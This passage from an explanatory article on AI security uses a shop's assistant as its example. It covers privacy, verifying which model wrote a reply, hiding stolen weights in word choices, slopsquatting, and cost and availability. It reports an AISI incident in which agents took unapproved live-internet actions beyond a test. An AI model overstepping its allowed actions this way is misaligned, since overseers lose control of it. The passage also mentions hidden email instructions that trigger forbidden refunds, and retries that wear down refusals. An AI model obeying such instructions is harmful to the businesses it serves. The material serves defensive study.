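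None of this reveals a customer's address, but an attacker could use it to choose which published flaws to try, since researchers have found critical ones in vLLM and SGLang. An honest customer could use the same method to check that a provider is using the GPUs it advertises. Wimbauer and colleagues say that the method may not work at all on the proprietary systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because it needs reference copies of the candidate systems. They see little prospect of removing the differences completely. Adding enough noise to mask them would also change some answers, and limiting the number of queries would slow attackers down but not stop those with several accounts. Someone can also use permitted variation to send information out deliberately, for example by hiding stolen model weights in it.

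### When randomness protects a secret

Random variation made the server harder to identify and would make Quantamination harder to exploit, but this alone does not make a model's ordinary variability a privacy measure. Some privacy methods do rely on randomness. The best-known standard for them is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what an observer sees.

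Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, a paper on Meta's software for privacy testing, give the usual definition. Let M be a procedure with a random element, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If D contains Ana's record and D′ does not, no output may be much more likely with her record than without it. A small ε keeps the two probabilities close, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are 0, the probabilities must be equal, as probabilistic noninterference requires.

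Suppose the shop asks customers whether they have ever returned an item, and the survey software reports each true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%. A reported "yes" is three times as likely for someone who has returned an item as for someone who has not, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. No single reported answer proves whether a customer has returned an item, but the shop can estimate the overall share from thousands of answers. The protection weakens if the software draws fresh noise each time the shop repeats the question. Ten reported answers from one customer can favour one possibility by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The software should therefore draw the noise once for each customer and reuse the reported answer.

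Developers of differentially private models do something similar by adding calibrated noise during training. The noise becomes part of the weights. Anything someone later computes from those weights, including a million replies, is subject to the same limit on what it can reveal about any one training record.

Ordinary sampling is also random, but it doesn't guarantee such a limit. Suppose that adding Ana's record could never change any token's score by more than Δ. The numerator and denominator of the softmax formula could then each change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T), so no token's probability could change by more than a factor of e^(2Δ/T). For a reply of L tokens, the limit would be e^(2ΔL/T), making sampling differentially private with ε = 2ΔL/T. Even with a Δ of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a reply of 300 tokens, ε would be 6, which allows a factor of about 400. In practice, ordinary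 training places no useful limit on Δ, because memorizing a passage means raising the scores of its tokens. Greedy decoding removes even this protection, because the limit becomes infinite as T approaches 0. Top-k and top-p sampling can also remove it, because one record may determine whether a token is in the permitted set or has zero probability.

The two novels illustrate the gap, though a proper test would compare the same passage in two models, one trained with it and one without. To have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries, a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per query. In the newer novel, no unseen passage in the final comparison exceeded about 10⁻²¹. The ratio is 3 × 10¹⁶, which corresponds to an ε of about 38. Raising δ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ would satisfy the inequality for the *Da Vinci Code* passage on a single query, but it would also allow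 the disclosure, because the passage would still have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries.

Melis and colleagues say that differential privacy's worst-case limits are often too conservative and can make models much less useful. Their software therefore attacks a model and measures how well the attacks work. If an attack correctly picks out 1% of the training records but wrongly picks out only 0.1% of other records, then ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, when δ = 0. Such a test can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but a failed attack proves much less, as with Anderson's tiger teams.

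The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If Ana's address appears in ten training records, the inequality has to be applied ten times, and with δ = 0 the limit grows from e^ε to e^(10ε). The guarantee does not cover the address that the assistant looks up while handling her order. That address enters through the context, so noise added during training does not limit how often the assistant repeats it to the wrong person.

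## Integrity when outputs and actions vary

Even if the shop's assistant never gives Ana's address to a stranger, it can still tell her the wrong returns deadline, issue a refund that the policy forbids, or send a reply that somebody has altered on the provider's server. In the broad sense that some writers on AI security now use, all of these are failures of integrity, but they raise different questions:

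- Content: is the output right?
- Authority: was the system allowed to take this action?
- Provenance: did the stated model produce this output, and has anyone altered it?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A well-written message from the model the shop pays for can still confirm a forbidden refund. If the provider quietly substitutes a cheaper model, it may still give Ana the right deadline.

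### What a checksum can establish

The traditional tool for checking integrity is a checksum, a short number that software calculates from a file. With a cryptographic checksum, or hash, nobody can feasibly change the file without changing the number, so anyone who has the hash of a good copy can check another copy against it.

Comparing outputs works well when only one output is correct. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same declared source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If the shop builds a program itself and the result matches the version it downloaded, the download came from that source code. If the two differ, somebody may have tampered with the server that built the download. A match rules out tampering during the build, but not mistakes in the source code.

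The assistant's replies have no single correct version. If the shop stored one good answer to Ana's complaint and required every new reply to match it, it would reject many other good answers. It could accept any reply with the same meaning, but checking meaning might require another model, whose results also vary. A checksum also can't show whether an action was authorized, because the command to refund £20 on order A173 consists of the same characters whether Ana returned the item or an attacker hid an instruction in an email. For provenance, a mismatch between the original text and a rerun does not show that the provider switched models, because the same model can produce different text each time.

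A provider can still use a checksum to confirm that a server has loaded the right weights, and a hash recorded when the model finishes a reply will reveal any later change to that reply. Neither check shows that the server used those weights to write the reply.

### Flaws in generated code

Generated code gives firmer evidence about content than support emails do, because software can detect some of its errors automatically. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to write C++ solutions to 851 competitive-programming tasks. Each model attempted each task three times at temperature 1. After discarding responses without usable code, the researchers compared the remaining 7,223 programs with 1,695 human solutions to the same tasks.

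Mahmud and colleagues ran generated and human-written programs with sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and invalid arithmetic as a program runs. The sanitizers found violations in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for the task and for how many tests each program passed, they estimated that the odds of a violation were about twice as high for generated code as for human-written code.

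They also used a formal checker, which translates a program into logical formulas and searches for any input that would cause a violation, up to a limited number of loop repetitions. The table shows how much the results varied between sets of solutions. The formal checker's figures cover only the programs for which it gave a conclusive result.

| Source of the code | Share with sanitizer violations, lowest to highest set | Spread (percentage points) | Spread in formal checker's failure rate (percentage points) |
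|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% to 8.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% to 10.3% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% to 10.0% | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Human authors (two sets) | 2.2% to 3.0% | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The sanitizer rates were therefore quite stable, even though sampling produced new programs each time. The formal checker's rates varied more, mainly because of one unusual set of Qwen programs. The checker's results also depended on how busy the computer was, because it had a 60-second time limit per program. Two runs with the same configuration disagreed on 537 programs.

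The rate of flawed programs can stay stable even if the flaws appear in different tasks each time. When 9% of a model's programs are flawed in each of three sets, the share of tasks with at least one flawed program is 9% if the same tasks are affected every time, and about 25% if the flaws occur at random. Mahmud and colleagues measured only the overall rates, which fit either pattern. The true share is probably between the two, since some tasks offer more opportunities for a particular mistake.

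Some types of flaw were also more common than others. Signed integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, appeared in about 5% of generated programs that compiled and 0.7% of human-written ones. Access beyond the end of a block of heap memory appeared in 2.4% and 0.2%, respectively. An attacker who knows that a company uses such a model cannot predict the flaws in a particular program, but would know which types to look for first.

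These results come from short puzzles and medium-sized open models, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about the most advanced systems. The sanitizers could find only errors that the available tests triggered. Of the 764 generated programs that ran at least one test and passed them all, 14 still had a violation.

Unlike the assistant's replies, generated code stops varying once a developer saves it, so the shop can test it as thoroughly as any other program. The shop can then use a checksum to confirm that it is running the version it tested.

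### Invented package names

Some errors in generated code are useful to attackers because they recur. Programmers usually install ready-made components, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names, upload malicious code under it and wait for a developer to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

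Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references and open models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of package references, and the one open model was no worse than the commercial ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common. Because each prompt ran only once per model, the experiment could not show how often a model repeats an invented name when asked the same question again. Recurrence across models may matter more to an attacker, because registering a single name can then reach customers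 of several companies.

Checking outputs took some care even here, where an output is right if the package exists. An earlier count listed 127 package names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them came from correct code. These were import names, which the code uses to load a package's software and which can differ from the name of the package itself. The count included them as if they were package names.

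Two models with the same error rate can differ in how useful their errors are to an attacker. Suppose developers often ask two models the same question, and each model recommends an invented package in 5% of its answers. The first always invents the same name, while the second chooses evenly among 500 names, so each appears in 0.01% of its answers. An attacker who asks the first model 100 times will almost certainly see its invented name, and registering it covers all of that model's errors. Asking the second model 100 times reveals about five different names, and registering all five covers about 0.05% of its answers, compared with 5% for the first model.

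*PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing invented package names, describes how attackers could monitor popular models and register the names they invent most often. Variation gives developers some protection because it spreads the errors over more names. Fully repeatable inference would remove that protection, since every developer who sent the same prompt would get the same invented name. It would not make the answers correct either. In one comparison averaged over several models, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of recommended packages were invented with the default settings and 19.3% with greedy decoding.

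Package names, unlike customer service replies, can be compared with a complete list. An installer can refuse any name missing from the registry, but this stops working once an attacker registers the name. A useful check would also have to consider who published the package, how old it is and what the code does.

So far, such registrations seem to be uncommon. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months. The list of names had accidentally been public during that time, but the published names were registered at about the same rate as unpublished ones. The data rule out publication having raised the rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. Still, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. Someone registered another with malware after the experiment. Churilov estimates that a similar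 search for names would cost about $1,160, which would not deter a serious criminal.

### Actions that differ between runs

When the output is a command, the shop must also check whether the assistant was allowed to issue it. The same command can be authorised in one run and forbidden in the next. For example, a £20 refund may be allowed if the order record shows a return, but not if the assistant skipped the lookup and relied on the customer's claim.

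An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much an agent's actions can vary between runs. AISI ran agents through a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unapproved actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other two in a single run. A tester who had looked at only one randomly chosen Mythos 5 run would have had about a four in five chance of seeing no such action.

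The figure of 10 in 122 cannot be treated as a per-attempt failure probability, because the runs involved seven models and two simulated networks, and some of the instructions were faulty. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agents' conduct varied, but the incident does not show that non-determinism caused the variation.

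AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the exercise, so a test that recorded only whether an agent solved the exercise would have missed the problem. The shop could miss forbidden refunds in the same way if it judged the assistant by how many complaints it resolved, since these refunds also tend to satisfy customers. The shop needs to check each action against the rules and records at that moment, preferably with an ordinary program outside the model.

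### Checking which model wrote a reply

A provider may run a different model from the one it advertises, whether to save money or by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that prevented the model from selecting the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The paper also cites tests of companies that hosted the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in their use of software tools.

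The obvious check is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the texts, but rounding can make even honest copies diverge. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", that allows for this. It has four steps:

1. The provider writes the reply using a random seed that the verifier also knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, which recomputes the scores for every position in a single pass.
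3. At each position, the verifier measures how far the provider's token was from the one that the seed should have produced.
4. The verifier averages these measurements over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

In the second step, the trusted copy processes the provider's text instead of writing its own, so an early difference does not give the two copies different contexts for the rest of the reply. This is also faster than writing a reply, because the model can process all the positions at once.

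The measurement in the third step depends on how the software samples. Many serving programs use a method that gives the same probabilities as drawing a number and finding its interval, but is faster on a GPU. They add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total:

total for token i = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

The score zᵢ and temperature T are the same as in the softmax formula, and the noise gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution. The seed determines the noise, so the verifier can reproduce it exactly. The divergence is the total for the verifier's preferred token minus the total for the token the provider reported.

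Take the shop's three candidate tokens again, at a temperature of 1, and suppose that the seed gives the noise values in the table.

| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Divergence if the provider reports this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup | 3 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 0 |
| escalate | 2 | 1.08 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| refund | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.60 |

The verifier expects "lookup". If the provider reports "escalate", a tiny rounding difference could explain it, but "refund" is much harder to explain. Without the seed, neither would be very suspicious, because ordinary sampling sometimes chooses each of them. Sharing the seed removes nearly all of this variation, and in the experiments more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

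To set the threshold, the verifier collects measurements from setups known to be honest. These can include different types of GPU and different ways of dividing the model among GPUs, so that the threshold allows for ordinary rounding differences. The verifier also caps very large divergences so that a few odd tokens do not dominate the average.

### How well the method detects a substitute

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens gets a higher divergence than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table uses a stricter version, which considers only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. Its results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

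| What the provider did wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored cached values in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

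The paper's main result for 4-bit weights is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but the AUC falls to 0.977 when false alarms are held below 1%. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect because a slightly degraded model still produces the expected token more than 95% of the time.

The method failed to detect the temperature change because the honest setups already differed. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A wide tolerance for honest variation therefore makes small deviations harder to detect.

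A simpler check, which needs no seed, compares how improbable the provider's tokens are on average with the average for an honest run. But a provider can defeat it by using a cheaper model and adjusting the temperature until the averages match. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

Other methods give stronger or quicker evidence but are less convenient. In a second method from the same paper, the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.985 under the stricter measure. However, a dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send a valid record, so this method does not show that the model generated the text. A cryptographic proof could verify the whole computation, but one system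 that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### What the shop could verify

The shop could use Token-DiFR to check whether its provider is generally running the right model. It would be much less useful for checking whether someone had changed "£20" to "£200" in one reply, because a single altered token barely affects an average over thousands, and a large divergence at one position does not prove tampering. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used a closely related score and found that about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the most suspicious score possible. If those tokens occurred independently, about 26% of honest 300-token replies would contain at least one.

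The shop would also need the model's weights, so it could test a provider of an open model. For a closed model, only the company that holds the weights could run the test. The provider would have to accept the shop's seeds and disclose how its software samples.

Greedy decoding needs no seed, so customers can already test open models at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per company. Two companies' outputs were consistent with what they advertised. The other three companies' outputs diverged more, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. A large divergence therefore shows that something differs from the reference setup, not necessarily that the service is worse. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by running the advertised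 model only for requests at temperature 0.

### Model weights hidden in ordinary replies

An attacker who controls the provider's server could steal the model itself by hiding its weights in the choice of words, as in the "Hi" and "Hello" example. The weights are a long string of 0s and 1s. Whenever two tokens would both look normal, the attacker can choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer then reads the replies and reassembles the weights. A choice among k acceptable tokens can carry log₂ k bits, so a choice among 16 can carry four bits.

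A filter for strange text might miss data hidden in replies, because every reply could read naturally. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a random sample of replies with the shared-seed method. Once the seed is fixed, most positions have only one token that an honest server would plausibly produce. To hide data at those positions, an attacker would have to choose a different token, which the verifier may notice.

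The verifier still has to permit some variation because of rounding. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of these positions has two candidates, the average capacity is 0.02 × log₂ 2, or 0.02 bits per token. A 500-token reply could then carry about 10 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. This deliberately simplified estimate assumes that the accomplice does not know the seed and that the attacker has little time to search for replies with unusually many such positions.

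In the tests on real models, some honest tokens also looked very suspicious. Rejecting every such token would cause too many false alarms, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second check based on how the model ranked the tokens before any noise was added. A token that does not fit the seed but was among the model's eight highest-scoring candidates is suspicious, but a choice among eight can carry only three bits. A token from outside that group is more dangerous, because a free choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry almost 16 bits.

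For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that this limits the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. If an attacker could have copied a one-terabyte model in a day, the theft would now take more than 200 days. By then, the provider might have found the intruder or replaced the model. But the comparison assumes the attacker could otherwise fill the entire output with stolen data. An attacker who already kept the replies readable would have been slower even without the check, so it would probably slow them by less than a factor of 200.

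The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. A provider that checks a million items a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

The limit also holds only if the verification server and the logs are trustworthy and the attacker cannot predict which replies the verifier will check. Rinberg and colleagues allow for an accomplice who chooses the prompts, but they leave open how many extra close calls a carefully designed prompt could create. They also assume that information can leave only through the text of the replies. An attacker who can send signals through the timing of the replies, or steal a disk, does not need to hide information in the wording.

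## Availability when response length, cost and success vary

A monitoring page can show that the shop's assistant answered every request this month even though some customers got no useful help. Suppose Ana asks about a late parcel. On one run, the assistant finds the order and replies within seconds. On another, it repeats the same lookup until it times out, and on a third it refuses to discuss the order. The server was up in all three cases, but the U.S. Code's definition of availability requires reliable access, and Ana can't rely on a service that completes the same task on some runs but not others. The definition sets no failure rate at which access stops being reliable, so the shop has to choose its own limits for how long a reply may take, how often a task may fail, and how often the assistant may refuse a legitimate request.

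### Length, time and cost

A reply with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long to generate. An agent's bill grows faster than its number of steps, because the software sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model's total input is 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 times that amount over 20 steps, and 820 times over 40. Doubling the steps therefore almost quadruples the input, although providers charge less for cached text.

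Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents with eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. The factor of up to 30 given in their abstract is the extreme. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, made 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five similar problems. Typically, about two-thirds of identical runs cost within a factor of 1.34 of their usual amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two papers roughly agree.

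Smékal found that cutting a full task description down to a bare user story raised the average cost by 29.7%, but none of the descriptions measurably changed how much the cost varied between identical runs.

More expensive runs are often no more accurate. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models also forecast their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it. *TokenCast* (2026) instead updates a forecast while the agent works and gives a range for the remaining token use.

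Greedy decoding does not remove this variation. *RCCM* (2026) compares 960 answers collected at temperature 0 with earlier answers collected under the same settings. Only 230 had identical text. The recorded stop state, which presumably shows whether an answer finished or hit the token limit, changed for 44 answers, and 78 answers switched between correct and incorrect. Even identical text can vary in price. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) gives an example in which two customers receive the same German text, but the model generates it as 26 tokens for one and 28 for the other, who pays 7.7% more.

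### Success on every trial

The closest public test to the shop's situation comes from τ-bench, a family of customer-service benchmarks. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes a version in which an agent works for an imaginary bank. The agent talks to a simulated customer, finds the relevant rules among 698 documents and makes an average of 9.5 tool calls per task. Sierra reports the single-trial success rate and pass^4, the chance that four trials all succeed. The last two columns of the table are derived from those figures.

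| Best model | One trial | All four trials | All four, if every task were equally hard | Three more successes after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 passed all four trials of a task about ten times as often as it would have if every task had been equally hard, so it must complete some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Still, once it had completed a task, its chance of completing the same task three more times in a row was only slightly above 50%.

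Single-trial scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, but gives no result for repeated trials. That average is consistent with a pass^4 from 6.9%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 51.3%, if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

On older and easier τ-bench tasks, the best models succeed more than 80% of the time, but agents with similar averages can still differ in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails at the same task. Princeton's *Benchmark* page ranks agents on 26 airline tasks. The top agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.77, while the second has 78.5% and only 0.50. The shop would need both numbers, because consistent failure also counts as consistency, and an agent that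 completed only 32.1% of the tasks scored 0.69.

Setting the temperature to 0 may not reduce this variation either. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each configuration 30 times and found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more.

### Refusing a legitimate request

Larsen's experiment on unstable refusals used only harmful requests, which a model should refuse. Availability suffers when the assistant refuses a legitimate request, such as a complaint that a kitchen knife arrived broken, and Larsen did not measure such refusals. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that decisions were somewhat less stable for requests of several sentences, and more stable for requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb". Customer emails tend to be long and seldom contain such words, so decisions about them may be less stable,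 but this would need to be tested on real emails.

Making refusals consistent is only a partial remedy. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that switches to greedy decoding when a refusal is predicted, so that the prompt gets the same refusal with every random seed. This protects well against an attacker who keeps trying, but if the model wrongly refuses the customer's request about the broken knife, the customer will also get the same refusal every time.

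### Twenty steps and a retry

If a complicated complaint takes 20 independent steps, and each has a 99% chance of meeting its deadline, the chance that all 20 do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Out of 1,000 such complaints, about 180 would have at least one late step. For all 20 steps to be on time in 99% of cases, each step would have to be on time 99.95% of the time. A late step does less harm if the shop promises only a total time, because quick steps can make up for it, but a step that fails outright can stop the whole run.

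Retries are very effective against independent failures. If the software may try each step twice, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.01², or one in 10,000, and all 20 steps succeed 99.8% of the time. Retries help much less when the cause outlasts them, as with an overloaded server. Suppose half of the 1% failure rate comes from such causes. One retry per step then raises the overall success rate from 82% to only about 90%, and further retries cannot raise it above 90.5%. Retries can also prolong an overload. If every customer's software makes three extra attempts, the overloaded server receives up to four times as many requests.

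Non-determinism makes some retries more useful, since a perfectly repeatable model would fail on the same email again. But the software can retry only the failures it detects, such as timeouts. A reply with the wrong returns deadline looks like a success. Retrying refusals automatically is a bad idea because some of them are correct. If the model refuses a forbidden request in 17 of 20 runs, software that makes up to four attempts will get a compliant reply 48% of the time, and the attacker needs to send only one email.

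### How a retry can refund twice

Suppose the assistant orders a £20 refund and the payment program pays it, but the confirmation gets lost. The request times out, the software retries it, and Ana receives £40. The usual protection is to make the operation idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop can attach a unique key to each refund and have the payment program store the keys it has processed. When a key arrives again, the program returns the earlier result without paying again.

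A model's variability can defeat this protection if the model writes the key itself, or if the payment program checks for duplicates by comparing commands. When the software reruns the model after a timeout, the second run may produce a command for £25 instead of £20, and the program will treat it as a new refund. Saving the first command and resending it unchanged is safer. Ordinary software should create the key from the recorded return, because a key for the whole order would block a legitimate second refund if Ana sent back two items separately.

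### Attacks that run up the bill

Attackers can exploit variable length by making a model generate far more than the task needs. OWASP, a community organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, calls the weakness "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. The resulting load can slow or stop the service. If the operator pays per use, the attack may instead run up a ruinous bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". Unbounded consumption ranked tenth in the 2025 list and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, sixth in the 2026 revision.

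Limiting the number of requests is not enough to control cost. If the shop allows 100 requests an hour and a typical request uses 500 tokens, they use 50,000 tokens in total. An attacker who makes each request use 30,000 tokens can use 3 million an hour without exceeding the limit. At an invented price of £10 per million tokens, the hourly cost rises from 50p to £30.

A limit on total spending caps the cost of an attack, but an attacker can still use it to cut off service. If the shop stops the assistant once it has spent £100 in a day, an attacker can use up the £100 early in the day and leave everyone else without service. The shop therefore also needs separate limits for each customer. OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, and caps on both queued and total actions. The caps on actions matter most for an agent, because a single email can set off a long series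 of lookups.

The attack would also work on a deterministic model, which would be an even more convenient target because an input that once produced a very long output would do so every time. Ordinary variation makes an attack harder to recognise, because expensive runs also happen by accident. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that one version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 output tokens on a benchmark where another version, which writes out its reasoning, needed 48,000. The likely causes include an endless repetition loop. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* lists such unpredictable costs among the dangerous properties of agents and describes agents that get stuck rereading the same material.

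### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's servers gave some users worse answers some of the time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, the company's routing software sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to the way the company spread its load made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
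- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
- At about the same time, new token-selection code exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The stray characters and the missing tokens had separate causes, though they are easy to mistake for one bug. The servers kept answering throughout, so measuring uptime would have revealed little about either problem.

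The damage was also uneven. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, about 15% of an agent's 20-step runs contain at least one misrouted request. If every request in a run goes to the same server, only 0.8% of runs are affected, but every request in those runs is misrouted.

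Anthropic writes that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its tests were too noisy to catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there anyway. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

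These were ordinary software and configuration faults, and the routing error would have affected a repeatable model too. Variation mainly delayed the diagnosis. As part of the repair, Anthropic replaced a fast approximate calculation with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency.

### Budgets, percentiles and fallbacks

The simplest remedy is to limit how many tokens the model may write, but a limit that is too low cuts off good answers. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. The higher limit therefore adds little to the cost of ordinary requests, but a runaway reply can cost four times as much.

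A token limit that works today can also fail after an unannounced model update. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes a translation study in which a hosted model completed all 300 documents with a limit of 2,048 tokens. When the study later used the same model name, code and prompts, the model returned nothing for 185 documents because it had begun to write out its reasoning and used up the limit before reaching the answer. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens fixed most cases, but the model still did not finish 34 documents.

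The shop could also set a budget for a whole run. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that Smékal measured, a budget of twice the typical cost would stop about 0.9% of runs. Some of those runs would have succeeded, since expensive runs do not fail much more often than moderate ones. The typical cost is also uncertain for a new kind of task. After one cheap trial run, Smékal had to multiply the predicted cost by 1.9 to cover the average cost of 90% of settings, and ten trial runs reduced that factor only to 1.7.

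Service targets should use percentiles because an average can be low even when some customers wait a long time. If 95 customers get a reply in 20 seconds and five wait ten minutes, the average is 49 seconds. These waits would also meet a target of one minute for 95% of replies, but not for 99%. Whatever percentile the shop chooses, the target doesn't limit how long the remaining customers wait. The shop must also count stopped runs and wrongful refusals as misses, or it could improve its figures by cutting off every slow reply.

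When a budget runs out, the assistant needs a fallback. It could pass the case to an employee, which is slower and may overwhelm the staff if 180 of 1,000 complaints arrive this way. It could switch to a cheaper model, which would probably give worse answers. The shop would also have to test that model against attacks, because anyone who can overload the main model can make the weaker one read their email. A fixed message confirming that the shop received the complaint costs little and never loops, but it doesn't tell Ana where her parcel is.

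## What repeatable inference would and would not fix

A provider can remove nearly all the variation between identical requests if it accepts slower servers. The shop would then get the same reply whenever it sent the same email with the same context, settings and seed. This would make many tests and investigations easier, but it would not stop the assistant from following a hidden instruction.

### Adding numbers in a fixed order

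With the temperature at 0 or the seed fixed, most of the remaining variation comes from rounding, which changes with batch size. The most direct remedy is to rewrite the GPU routines, called kernels, so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this for matrix multiplication, normalisation (a rescaling step) and attention (in which the model combines information from earlier tokens), the three kinds of calculation that involve long sums.

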